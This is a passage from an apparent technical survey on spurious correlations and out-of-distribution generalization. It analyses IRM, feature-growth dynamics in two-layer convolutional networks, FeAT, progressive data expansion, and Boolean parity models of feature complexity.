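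IRM and GroupDRO mostly matched or exceeded ERM on frozen features, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that they trailed it by 5 to 10 points on some DomainNet domains when training the whole network. Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that such methods, when they work, do so by improving the linear classifier. This fits a proof by Chen and colleagues that training with a practical version of the IRM objective alone cannot learn new features. Invariance seems to contribute little even to the improvement in the classifier, since IRM's accuracy declined as its penalty grew, and reweighting the domains achieved nearly the same accuracy without any penalty.

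More recent evidence shows that whitening can also do harm. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) reports that covariance whitening of frozen features lowered accuracy by 19 points on a ResNet-50 and by between 42 and 51 points on two models pretrained on much larger datasets. It explains that whitening can be unsafe when it doesn't account for how the classifier uses the features. The result is a reason for caution about adding whitening to a finished model, but it doesn't test DARE, which fits its classifier to whitened features from the start.

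### What the theorems take for granted

All three theorems assume x = A_eε, so the frozen features must be a linear transformation of the true variables in both training and unseen domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues infer this from the cheating experiment rather than deriving it from the training of a network, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. A linear classifier needs only a few directions that separate the classes, one for each pair, whereas the model requires the entire representation to be linear in ε. A representation could therefore do well in the experiment and still distort or mix the variables in ways that a covariance matrix doesn't describe.

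Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, give a reason to expect such mixing. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent on data in which core features determine the label and background features are independent of it. A neuron that fires mostly for one class receives gradients mostly from that class's examples. The background features of those examples do not average out to zero, so the neuron learns them along with the core features. In their model the background features change sign in the test domain, and the network fails there although there was never a spurious correlation. A linear network does not behave this way in the same setting. Each ReLU neuron adds the core and background parts before the activation function, so no later linear map is guaranteed to separate them.

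Their experiments show that ERM-style training can also fall short when good features are available to copy. They trained randomly initialized networks to reproduce the representations that strong pretrained encoders of the same architecture, such as CLIP, gave to each training image. On the training distribution, linear classifiers performed as well on the copied features as on the original ones. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the pretrained ones, and they did worse on DomainNet and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera images.

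This doesn't directly contradict the cheating experiment, because Zhang and colleagues fitted their linear classifiers without test-domain data. Their result could be due to the wrong predictor, a representation that breaks down on new images, or both. It does show that matching a good representation on the training domains doesn't guarantee the good representation elsewhere that DARE's model needs.

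### Finding the invariant part can be computationally hard

Discarding the varying features requires finding the invariant ones. Gu and colleagues prove that this is computationally hard even for linear regression with two domains and unlimited data. Checking whether one set of variables has the same non-zero least-squares weights in both domains takes simple arithmetic, but d variables have 2^d − 1 non-empty subsets, and deciding whether any of them qualifies is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can decide this in all cases. The proof encodes logical formulas as pairs of covariance matrices, and it also covers the case where the data determine the invariant set uniquely.

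Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, establish a similar barrier for finite samples. Their hard examples consist of a vector Z and one more coordinate, W. The label depends on Z only through a single hidden direction v with few non-zero entries. W equals the label times a strength that differs between domains, plus noise, and two domains are enough. Only v maximizes a combined score for predictive power and stability across domains. An exhaustive search finds v from a number of samples polynomial in the problem size, but takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time algorithm that came reasonably close to v would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard.

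The barrier is conditional on that assumption, which is motivated by the planted clique problem (finding a hidden set of mutually connected points in a random network) but not derived from it. The spurious coordinate contributes little to the difficulty, since its covariance with the label visibly changes between the domains. An efficient algorithm can't find the core direction hidden in Z, and removing W would not make that direction easier to find. So the result is better seen as a limit on learning a core feature than on removing a spurious one.

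In simulations with 20 coordinates, 4 of them invariant, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best computationally efficient method to reach the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions that make the problem tractable. One is that the correlations or other simple statistics of the spurious features change measurably from domain to domain while those of the invariant features do not. DARE avoids the search similarly, by detecting variation from each domain's means and covariances and then using matrix computations and a convex fit. This requires assuming that those statistics contain everything that matters about how the domains differ.

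## Growth rates in two-layer convolutional networks

Domain-adjusted regression assumes its features are already learned. Chen and colleagues and Deng and colleagues tracked the weights of a small convolutional network during gradient descent to study how it learns features. The network applies the same weight vectors, called filters, to every patch of an image and adds up the results.

Chen and colleagues found that ERM learns both features together, while Deng and colleagues found that it barely learns the core feature at first. Most of the difference comes from the activation function, which the network applies to each filter's output.

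### Linear activation: growth at a steady rate

In the data of Chen and colleagues, each input has a feature patch and a noise patch. The feature patch is

$$x_1=y\,(c\,v_1+s\,v_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The sign c is +1 if the core feature agrees with the label and −1 if it disagrees, and s does the same for the spurious feature. The core feature agrees with a probability $p_c$ that is the same in every domain. The spurious feature agrees with probability p, the majority share, which varies between domains. The core feature is therefore stable but not always right, unlike the bird in Waterbirds.

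The network has m filters for each of the two classes:

$$f(x)=F_{+1}(x)-F_{-1}(x),\qquad F_j(x)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[\psi(w_{j,k}\cdot x_1)+\psi(w_{j,k}\cdot x_2)\big].$$

Here $x_2$ is the noise patch and ψ the activation function. The main theorem uses ψ(z) = z, which makes the network a linear classifier written with more weights than it needs. Let Λ be a filter's component along the core direction and Γ its component along the spurious direction, each counted as positive when it favours the filter's own class. With $z_i=y_if(x_i)$ for the margin of example i, a gradient step of size η gives

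$$\Lambda\leftarrow\Lambda+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_e\frac1{n_e}\sum_{i\in e}\frac{c_i}{1+e^{z_i}},\qquad \Gamma\leftarrow\Gamma+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_e\frac1{n_e}\sum_{i\in e}\frac{s_i}{1+e^{z_i}} .$$

The outer sum runs over the domains, and $n_e$ is the number of examples in domain e. Both steps depend on the current sizes of Λ and Γ only through the margins. At the start the margins are close to zero and every fraction is close to ±1/2, so each feature grows at a rate set by how often it agrees with the label.

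Chen and colleagues use two training domains. The core feature disagrees with the label 25% of the time in both, and the spurious feature disagrees 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other. In units of η/m, the core feature's growth rate is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and the spurious feature's is ½(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7. Their Theorem 4.1 states that both components converge and that the spurious one gains more at every step. The theorem requires plenty of data, small starting weights, little noise, features that agree with the label more than half the time, and a core feature that agrees less often than the spurious one does on average.

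The proof works with the sum and the difference of the two components because these evolve separately. The sum depends on the examples where the two features agree. Both features are right on 63.75% of the training examples and both wrong on 3.75%, so the sum of their contributions to the score rises to ln(63.75/3.75) = 2.83. The difference depends on the other examples. The spurious feature alone is right on 21.25% and the core feature alone on 11.25%, so the difference rises to ln(21.25/11.25) = 0.64.

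Solving for the two contributions gives 1.10 for the core feature and 1.73 for the spurious one. These are the log-odds that each feature is right, ln(0.75/0.25) and ln(0.85/0.15), and they minimize the training loss. Because the spurious feature has the larger weight, the sign of the score always follows it. Accuracy is 85% on the training domains and 10% on a domain where the spurious feature is wrong 90% of the time. Weights of 1.10 and 0, which are best on balanced data, give 75% accuracy on every domain.

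The proof only partly supports Chen and colleagues' explanation of why last-layer retraining works. The network contains both features, but every filter receives the same update, so each ends up with about 1.6 times as much of the spurious feature as of the core feature. The filters differ only because of their small random starting values, and a new last layer would have to magnify those differences to reach 75%.

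The theorem also does not cover the Waterbirds case. If the core feature is always right and p is 0.95, the initial rates are 1 for the core feature and 0.9 for the spurious one, so the core feature leads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers the strength of the correlations but not how difficult a feature is to learn. The experiments in *Complexity Matters* vary that difficulty by changing the features' computational complexity.

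### Cubic activation: growth that feeds on itself

Deng and colleagues make the core feature perfectly reliable but weak. Each input has three patches in random order:

- a core patch $\beta_c\,y\,v_c$,
- a spurious patch $\beta_s\,a\,v_s$, where a equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise,
- a patch of Gaussian noise.

The strengths satisfy β_c ≪ β_s. The network is $f(x)=\sum_j\sum_k\langle w_j,x^{(k)}\rangle^3$, summed over filters and patches, with no output weights to train. Let $C_j$ and $S_j$ be the components of filter j along the core and spurious directions, and let $\ell_i=1/(1+e^{z_i})$, which is near 1 for a badly misclassified example and near 0 for a well-fitted one. The updates are

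$$C_j\leftarrow C_j+\frac{3\eta\beta_c^3}{N}\Big(\sum_i \ell_i\Big)C_j^2,\qquad S_j\leftarrow S_j+\frac{3\eta\beta_s^3}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{majority}}\ell_i-\sum_{\text{minority}}\ell_i\Big)S_j^2 .$$

The squares come from the derivative of the cube. They make a component grow faster the larger it already is, so a small lead grows into a large one.

The table shows the effect by applying the same rates, Chen's 0.5 and 0.7, to both networks' growth laws. Both components start at the same value, and the table lists the core component when the spurious component reaches 1. The calculation omits the slowdown that begins once the networks fit the examples.

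| Growth law | Both start at | Core component when the spurious one reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (linear activation) | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Constant rate (linear activation) | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| Rate times current size squared (cubic activation) | 0.01 | 0.034 |
| Rate times current size squared (cubic activation) | 0.001 | 0.0035 |

Under the cubic activation, the core component stops at about 3.5 times its starting value, however small that value is, while under the linear activation the starting value hardly matters.

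Theorem 2.2 of Deng and colleagues covers training up to step T₀, which is about $1/(\eta\beta_s^3\sigma_0)$ ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ₀ is the scale of the random starting weights. By then the largest spurious component has grown to order 1/β_s, while every core component is still of order σ₀. The network then predicts a, so its accuracy is p overall and 0% in the minority groups.

To find out which feature wins, compare the two updates at the start, when every $\ell_i$ is 1/2. The spurious feature grows faster if

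$$\beta_c^3<\beta_s^3\,(2p-1).$$

At p = 0.95 the right-hand side is 0.9β_s³, so the spurious feature wins if the core strength is below about 97% of the spurious strength. At p = 0.75 the threshold is 79%. Both thresholds assume the two components start equal. If the largest core component starts 10% above the largest spurious one, the threshold at p = 0.95 falls to about 94%.

Winning the race is a weaker result than leaving the core feature untouched. With equal and very small starting values, the core component has grown by a factor of $1/(1-\beta_c^3/[\beta_s^3(2p-1)])$ when the spurious component takes off. For p = 0.95 this gives:

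| Core strength as a share of spurious strength | Growth of the core component by that time |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 95% | 21 times |

The proof that the core component stays at its starting scale assumes that β_c³ is vanishingly small. The condition with 2p − 1 appears only in the discussion after the theorem.

Deng and colleagues tested both cases on synthetic data with p = 0.98 and 40 filters. With a core strength of 0.2 and a spurious strength of 1, ERM had an accuracy of 97.7% overall and 0% in the worst group. When they swapped the two strengths, ERM learned the core feature, even though only 2% of the examples were in the minority.

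### Where the two analyses part

| | Chen and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Wrong on a fixed share of examples | Always right |
| Spurious feature | More reliable than the core feature, equally strong | Less reliable than the core feature, much stronger |
| Activation | Linear | Cubic |
| Growth at the start | Constant | Proportional to current size squared |
| Training covered | Until the weights converge | Until the spurious feature takes off |
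| Core component at the end | About 0.6 times the spurious one | Still at its random starting scale |

Chen and colleagues also consider nonlinear activations, but only in outline. They rely on a theorem by Hu and colleagues that a wide two-layer network with fixed output weights stays close to a linear model early in training. The theorem covers the squared loss and activations that are either piecewise linear, like ReLU, or smooth with bounded first and second derivatives. It does not cover the cubic function, whose derivatives are unbounded. Chen and colleagues rewrite their convolutional network as a two-layer network of this kind and conclude that it should learn both features in a similar way at first, with a small error. They leave the derivation for the squared loss to the reader, and their rewriting does not account for the two patches sharing the same filters.

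The starting scale matters as much as the shape of the activation. If a component starts at 1 and only needs to reach 1.1, its square changes from 1 to 1.21, so growth is nearly steady even with a cubic activation. Similarly, each filter in a very wide network with large starting weights needs to move only a little. Deng and colleagues use few filters and tiny starting weights, so a component has to grow many times over and the lead has time to compound.

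A pretrained network does not start this way either. ImageNet weights already respond strongly to birds, and under the square law a component that starts large has a large advantage. This may be one reason why real ERM networks correctly classify more than half of the worst Waterbirds group, where Theorem 2.2 would predict none.

### After the early period

Deng's theorem covers training only up to T₀, but the update equations still hold afterward. Every $\ell_i$ is positive, so a core component that starts above zero never stops growing. The spurious component stops growing when the majority and minority sums cancel, which happens when its contribution to the score reaches ln(p/(1 − p)). At that point the average of $\ell_i$ has fallen from 1/2 to 2p(1 − p), which is 0.039 at p = 0.98. The core feature then grows about 13 times more slowly than it would if the spurious feature were absent.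 The spurious feature suppresses the core feature in this way because it fits most of the examples, which removes most of the gradient.

With the strengths from the synthetic experiment, and without suppression, the core feature would take about 120 times as long as the spurious feature to start growing rapidly. With suppression, it would take about 1,500 times as long. The loss would be almost flat for most of that time. This calculation ignores noise, which in practice can help a network fit the minority examples in another way. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves suppression over a longer run, for a different task.

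Last-layer retraining would probably not work on Deng's network at time T₀ in the synthetic experiment. The small scale of the core components is harmless on its own, but the noise patch passes through the same filters and the same cubic activation. If the noise is independent between filters and the new last layer can cancel the spurious feature completely, the ratio of core signal to noise is roughly $\sqrt{J}\,(\beta_c/\sigma_p)^3$, where J is the number of filters and σ_p the noise strength. The experiment used J = 40, β_c = 0.2 and σ_p = 0.78, which gives a ratio of 0.11 and an accuracy of about 54%. Unlike the noiseless coordinate at scale 0.01, the core feature here is not decodable before it has grown.

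Both proofs assume plain gradient descent. In experiments on Boolean data with a simple spurious function and a more complex core function, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks trained with Adam, a widely used optimizer, rely more on the core features and less on the spurious ones than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

### Why the IRMv1 penalty does not find new features

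If ERM has learned both features, a training objective that uses several domains might be able to shift the weight to the core one. Chen and colleagues study IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization. It adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_e C_e^2$ to the ERM loss, with

$$C_e=\frac1{n_e}\sum_{i\in e}\ell'(z_i)\,z_i .$$

$C_e$ is the slope of the loss in domain e when all scores are multiplied by a common factor. It is negative if the scores in that domain are underconfident and positive if they are overconfident. It is zero if the scores are correctly scaled or if the network outputs zero for every input.

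Theorem 4.2 shows that when a network is trained from small random weights with a large λ, the penalty converges to zero while the core and spurious components both stay near zero. The result holds for any number of training domains and for smooth nonlinear activations. In the paper's simulation with λ = 10⁸, neither component grew.

Starting from converged ERM weights gives a different result. With the weights of 1.10 and 1.73 from the worked example, $C_e$ is −0.058 in the domain where the spurious feature is right 90% of the time and +0.058 in the domain where it is right 80% of the time. The classifier is too cautious in the first domain and overconfident in the second because it relies on a feature whose reliability varies. Chen and colleagues prove that the next IRMv1 step raises the core weight and lowers the spurious one. In this example, the penalty lowers the spurious weight by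 about twice as much as it raises the core weight.

Their Corollary 4.4 concerns a network in which ERM has learned the spurious feature but hardly any of the core feature. According to the corollary, the next IRMv1 step shrinks the core component further, but this depends on the size of the spurious weight, which the corollary doesn't specify. With a core weight of zero and a spurious weight of 1, the core weight falls if λ is above about 8. With a spurious weight of 1.73, the best value when the network uses only the spurious feature, the core weight rises for any λ. The corollary therefore describes networks whose scores are still underconfident in both domains, or nearly so. The penalty shrinks their core weights because it favours smaller scores overall.

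### Feature augmented training

Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the features ERM learns limits what methods such as IRMv1 can achieve afterwards. Their remedy, feature augmented training (FeAT), makes the network learn further features before any such method is applied:

1. Train the network with ERM.
2. Split the training set into examples that the network classifies correctly and examples that it gets wrong.
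3. Attach a new last layer and train again. Minimize the largest loss over the groups of misclassified examples, and add the loss of the earlier last layers on the examples they classified correctly, so that the network keeps its old features.
4. Repeat until the training accuracy falls below a threshold, then average the last layers.

Coloured digits show how this works. As in the worked example, the digit's shape is the core feature and its colour is the spurious one. After the first round, accuracy was 85.1% on the training data and 11.1% on the test domain, almost exactly what a classifier using only colour would score. The misclassified examples are then mostly those with the wrong colour. After the second round, training accuracy was 71.9% and test accuracy was 70.6%, close to the 75% achievable from shape. After a third round, test accuracy fell to 10.1%, and accuracy on the examples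 the network was supposed to retain fell from 88.1% to 43.8%, so the method depends on stopping at the right time.

Chen and colleagues then froze the features and trained a classifier on them with IRMv1. They compared FeAT with Bonsai, an earlier method that trains the whole network several times from new starting weights and combines the features.

| Coloured digits | ERM features | Bonsai features | FeAT features | Best possible from shape |
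|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape right 75% of the time, colour 90% and 80% | 59.8% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 75% |
| Shape right 90% of the time, colour 80% and 75% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 90% |

Results on six real datasets were much closer. With IRMv1 as the second stage, FeAT beat ERM features on five of them, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, and the largest gain was on a dataset where repeated runs with ERM features differed by more than 7 points. Last-layer retraining tests more directly whether FeAT learns better core features. On the five datasets where Chen and colleagues tried it, refitting on FeAT features instead of ERM features raised the score by 0 to 1.6 points. ERM had evidently learned most of what FeAT could find there, which supports the claim that the weights are the main problem more than the claim that ERM's features are a bottleneck.

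### Warming up on balanced data

Deng and colleagues draw a different lesson from their updates, which is to give the core feature a head start. If the two groups are equally large, the majority and minority sums in the spurious update cancel at the start of training and the spurious component does not grow. If the network later begins to rely on the spurious feature, minority examples get the larger $\ell_i$ and the update pushes the component back. The core component keeps growing all the while. Their method, progressive data expansion, uses group labels and has two stages:

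1. Take as many examples from each group as the smallest group contains, and train on this balanced set. For Waterbirds it has 224 images, 56 from each group.
2. Add a few more training examples at a time, 10 for Waterbirds, and continue training after each addition.

The method uses momentum throughout, replacing the current gradient with a running average of past gradients. Deng and colleagues argue that this average still contains the core direction when the unbalanced examples arrive, so the core feature keeps growing.

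Their synthetic data give only weak support for that explanation. The full method reached 93.0% worst-group accuracy. Resetting the momentum after the warm-up lowered this only to 92.5%, while adding all the remaining data at once lowered it to 74.2%. The square law is a simpler explanation for why the head start lasts. With core strength 0.2, spurious strength 1 and p = 0.98, the core component grows faster once it is about 11 times larger than the spurious one, with or without momentum. But on Waterbirds, performance fell quickly after a reset, so momentum may matter more in real networks.

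The table gives worst-group accuracy on three standard datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Training on the balanced subset only | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.7% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| Last-layer retraining on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Most of the gain came from the warm-up, after which the network had already reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA. Progressive data expansion reached its best Waterbirds result after about 9 epochs, compared with 92 for group DRO. Last-layer retraining did better on Waterbirds, although it starts from an ERM network that, according to Theorem 2.2, should have learned almost nothing about birds. Progressive data expansion beat retraining by 2.7 points on CelebA and 1.4 points on CivilComments.

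### The same race without compounding

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive a condition like Deng's in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, and the kernel, which is how much a gradient step on one example changes the score of another, stays constant during training. They assume that separate parts of the network process the core and spurious features, and that each part's kernel is a constant strength, $k_c$ or $k_s$, times the product of the two examples' feature signs.

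At the start of training the core part of every score then moves towards the true label at speed $k_c/2$. The spurious part moves towards the spurious feature's value at speed $k_s(2p-1)/2$. The spurious feature leads if

$$k_s(2p-1)>k_c,$$

with no cubes. For $k_c$ = 0.5, $k_s$ = 1 and p = 0.95 the speeds are 0.25 and 0.45, so majority margins rise at 0.70 and minority margins fall at 0.20. Fazla and Hashemi prove that for some initial time the expected margins are positive for the majority and negative for the minority. They do not say how long that time is. Since the kernel is constant, the lead does not compound as it does under the cubic activation.

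Fazla and Hashemi check their condition on a linear model with inputs (β_c y, β_s a), where the kernel strengths are the squared feature scales, β_c² and β_s². The theorem's condition is therefore β_s²(2p − 1) > β_c², but they compare the scales without squaring them and report a transition consistent with that version. At p = 0.95, the spurious feature leads if the core scale is below 95% of the spurious scale under the squared condition, 90% under the unsquared one, and 97% under Deng's cubic one. The three conditions would be hard to tell apart in an experiment at such a high majority share.

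The analysis also allows the strengths to vary between examples. A minority example's margin then falls at first only if its spurious strength times the dataset's net spurious signal exceeds its core strength times the total core signal. A waterbird with vivid markings in front of a blurred forest could therefore be learned correctly from the start, while a small, distant one in front of a sharp forest would be misclassified.

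Noise can also determine which feature a two-layer network relies on early in training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) bounds the core feature's contribution to the early output using each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is its noise level divided by its strength. The contribution is at most proportional to the spurious feature's ratio divided by the core feature's. If the background varies little within its class and the birds vary a lot, the early output depends almost entirely on the background, even when the bird predicts the label better.

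## Feature complexity and correlation strength in Boolean models

In most of the models so far, a feature is a direction or a patch of the input, and the core and spurious features differ in reliability, strength or noise. Features can also differ in how many pixels a network has to combine to recognize them, as a bird and a lake do. *Complexity Matters*, by Qiu, Kuang and Goel, isolates that difference using inputs that are strings of +1s and −1s. Both features are exact functions of the string, and the core function is harder to learn than the spurious one.

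### Strings with two hidden functions

A string x has n entries. The core function $f_c$ depends on one set of entries, the spurious function $f_s$ depends on another, and the remaining entries are irrelevant. Each function outputs +1 on half of all strings and −1 on the other half. The label is always $f_c(x)$. With probability p, a training string comes from those on which the two functions agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. Each string then has the probability

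$$P_p(x)=2^{-n}\big[1+(2p-1)\,f_c(x)\,f_s(x)\big].$$

At p = 1/2 all strings are equally likely. For any p, the core entries on their own are uniformly random, and so are the spurious entries. Only the two functions' values are correlated.

Qiu and colleagues use two families of functions. A parity of degree d is the product of d chosen entries, so it equals +1 when an even number of them are −1. A staircase of degree d is the sum

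$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d .$$

The staircase label is +1 if the sum of the staircase terms is zero or more and −1 otherwise. For the entries (+1, −1, −1), the parity is +1. The staircase terms are +1, −1 and +1, so the staircase label is also +1. Flipping the second entry reverses the parity but leaves the staircase label at +1. Flipping any one entry reverses a parity, which is partly why parities are hard to learn.

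### Difficulty as the cost of finding a feature

These functions differ in how much work gradient descent needs to discover which entries matter. Neither noise nor scale can explain a preference between them, because the core function determines the label exactly and every entry has size 1. A network could also compute either function without error.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains why parities of higher degree take more work to learn. On uniformly random strings, the parities of two different sets of entries have exactly zero correlation. A guess that includes nine of the ten relevant entries therefore correlates with the label no better than a guess that includes none. A string of 20 entries, the length Qiu and colleagues used when they varied the degree of the spurious parity, has 4,845 sets of four entries and 184,756 sets of ten. An algorithm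 that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does in practice, needs on the order of $n^k$ queries to find a parity of degree $k$ in strings of $n$ entries.

The difficulty is computational, since about 18 examples contain enough information to identify the correct set of ten entries among 184,756 possible sets. Gaussian elimination can find a noise-free parity quickly, so this measure of difficulty is specific to gradient-based learners, the kind considered here.

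Staircase functions are much easier to learn than bare products of the same degree. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare $z_1z_2z_3$ with $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$. In the second function, $z_1$ alone correlates with the target, so a neuron's weight on $z_1$ can grow first, which can't happen with the bare product. Once the neuron responds to $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ creates a gradient on the weight for $z_2$, and the third term does the same for $z_3$. Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn almost every function whose terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new entry, using a number of examples proportional to the length of the string. It can't learn the bare product from that many examples in the same training regime.

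Description length gives a different ranking. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) models learning as choosing the hypothesis that minimizes the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to encode the labels given the hypothesis. The paper predicts that learners switch from simple shortcuts to complex features once there are enough data to justify the longer description, and neural networks followed this pattern on a semi-synthetic benchmark.

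A code that lists the relevant entries of a 20-entry string needs 17.5 bits for a core parity of degree 10 and 12.2 bits for a spurious parity of degree 4. At p = 0.9, correcting the spurious parity's mistakes takes another 0.47 bits per label, so the core parity gives the shorter code after about a dozen examples. At p = 0.99, it does so after about 65. Qiu and colleagues' networks sometimes failed to learn a core parity from 20,000 examples, so description length in this simple form can't account for their results.

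### How the delay depends on complexity and correlation

The main experiments train a two-layer network with 100 neurons by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, in batches of 64. Every batch contains new strings, so the network can't memorize examples. Qiu and colleagues measure progress by the core correlation, the average of $f_c(x)$ times the network's prediction over uniformly random strings. This correlation is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for random guessing. They record how long the network takes to reach 0.95, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy on balanced data.

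With parities of degree 4 and 10 at p = 0.9, the network learned to predict the spurious parity almost perfectly while its core correlation was still near zero. It learned the core parity much later. The delay was longer when the spurious function was simpler, but even a spurious function nearly as complex as the core one caused a substantial delay. Results for parities varied widely between runs when both p and the spurious degree were high. Staircase runs were consistent and showed the effect of a simpler spurious function more clearly.

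Correlation strength had little effect up to p of about 0.8, but beyond that, training time rose steeply. At p = 0.99 the network still eventually learned the core function perfectly, so a strong correlation delays learning on fresh data but doesn't prevent it.

When data are limited, the delay leads to lower accuracy. In experiments with 20,000 fixed strings, many runs on parities ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 strings, raising p substantially reduced the final core correlation. The same happened for staircases with 60,000 strings.

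Experiments on Dominoes images of cars and trucks gave similar results. The spurious feature was, from easiest to hardest, a handwritten 0 or 1, a handwritten 7 or 9, or a dress or coat. At p = 0.95, harder spurious features did less damage to networks trained from random weights. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to both the difficulty of the spurious feature and p. The Boolean model describes learning features from scratch, and pretrained networks mostly don't have to do this.

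### Where the first gradient points

Suppose a neuron's input weights all start at 1, and the network's output starts at zero because each neuron has a twin with the opposite output weight. If the input has an odd number of entries and the activation is ReLU, the neuron is active when most entries are +1. The first gradient on its weight for entry $j$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_j$ over the strings that activate it.

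The formula for $P_p(x)$ gives this average directly. For any function g,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[y\,g(x)]=\mathbb{E}[f_c(x)\,g(x)]+(2p-1)\,\mathbb{E}[f_s(x)\,g(x)],$$

where the averages on the right are over uniformly random strings. So the first gradient is the one the core task would produce alone, plus 2p − 1 times the one the spurious task would produce alone. At this stage the correlation doesn't weaken the core signal at all.

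Now let both functions be parities of even degree, $d_c$ and $d_s$. If entry j belongs to the core set, $f_c(x)x_j$ is the parity of the other $d_c-1$ core entries. If it doesn't, $f_c(x)x_j$ is a parity of $d_c+1$ entries. Barak and colleagues use this to show that the gradient reveals the relevant entries, because the majority function correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. Let $M_k$ be the size of the correlation between the majority of n entries and the parity of k of them, for odd k. These sizes satisfy

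$$M_{k+1}=\frac{k-1}{n-k}\,M_{k-1}\qquad(k\text{ even}),$$

and the correlations alternate in sign. The gradients on relevant and irrelevant entries therefore differ by

$$G_s=\frac{2p-1}{2}\big(M_{d_s-1}+M_{d_s+1}\big),\qquad G_c=\frac12\big(M_{d_c-1}+M_{d_c+1}\big)$$

for the spurious and core sets. Qiu and colleagues derive these gaps for parities.

Because $M_k$ shrinks roughly like $n^{-k/2}$, the ratio $G_s/G_c$ is about $(2p-1)\,n^{(d_c-d_s)/2}$ up to constants. For n = 25, degrees two apart and p = 0.9, this is 0.8 × 25 = 20. The constants depend on the degrees, and the exact ratios can be a good deal smaller:

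| Spurious degree | Core degree | Ratio from the power rule | Exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12,500 | 37 |

The spurious signal is stronger in every row, but its advantage for degrees 4 and 10 is hundreds of times smaller than the power rule suggests. The rule applies to long strings and low degrees, whereas a parity of degree 10 uses 10 of the string's 25 bits.

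Distinguishing a gap of size G from sampling noise takes about $1/G^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For degrees 2 and 4 at p = 0.9, the spurious gap is 0.067 and the core gap is 0.004. Finding the spurious entries therefore takes about 220 examples, and finding the core entries takes about 62,000.

Once a neuron has weights on the right entries, the output layer can build the parity from a few such neurons, because a parity depends only on the sum of its entries. For two entries with sum z, for example, with σ for the ReLU,

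$$\sigma(z+3)-4\,\sigma(z+1)+8\,\sigma(z-1)$$

equals +1 at z = 2, −1 at z = 0 and +1 at z = −2, which is the parity.

Qiu and colleagues use this construction to prove that the network can learn the spurious parity when the core parity has a much higher degree. In their proof, they take one large-batch gradient step on the first layer, set the weights with small gradients to zero, freeze that layer, and then train the output weights. The number of neurons must grow like 2 to the power of the spurious parity's degree.

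The factor 2p − 1 also appears in Fazla and Hashemi's condition, but they leave the strengths of the two features as unknowns. Here the strengths follow from the degrees of the two functions.

### The factor 4p(1 − p)

After this first stage, the network's score depends only on the spurious function. The best such score is $\gamma f_s(x)$ with γ = ln(p/(1 − p)), the same log-odds at which Deng and colleagues' spurious component stops growing. γ is 2.2 at p = 0.9 and 4.6 at p = 0.99.

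Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to its loss weight, $1/(1+e^{\text{margin}})$. A majority example has margin γ, so its loss weight is 1 − p. A minority example has margin −γ, so its loss weight is p. Multiplying each weight by the group's share of the data gives

$$\underbrace{p\,(1-p)}_{\text{majority}}\;+\;\underbrace{(1-p)\,p}_{\text{minority}}\;=\;2p(1-p).$$

The two groups now pull equally hard, just as they would in a balanced dataset. So the gradient no longer contains any net signal from the spurious function, and the core signal has the same direction as it would without the correlation. It is weaker, however, because of the same suppression as in Deng and colleagues' network. The combined weight was 1/2 while the network still output zero, so the core gradient has shrunk by the factor

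$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2}=4p(1-p).$$

| p | Spurious score γ | Combined loss weight | 4p(1 − p) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 times |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 25 times |

The factor is never zero when p is below 1, which fits the finding that the network eventually learns the core function even at p = 0.99.

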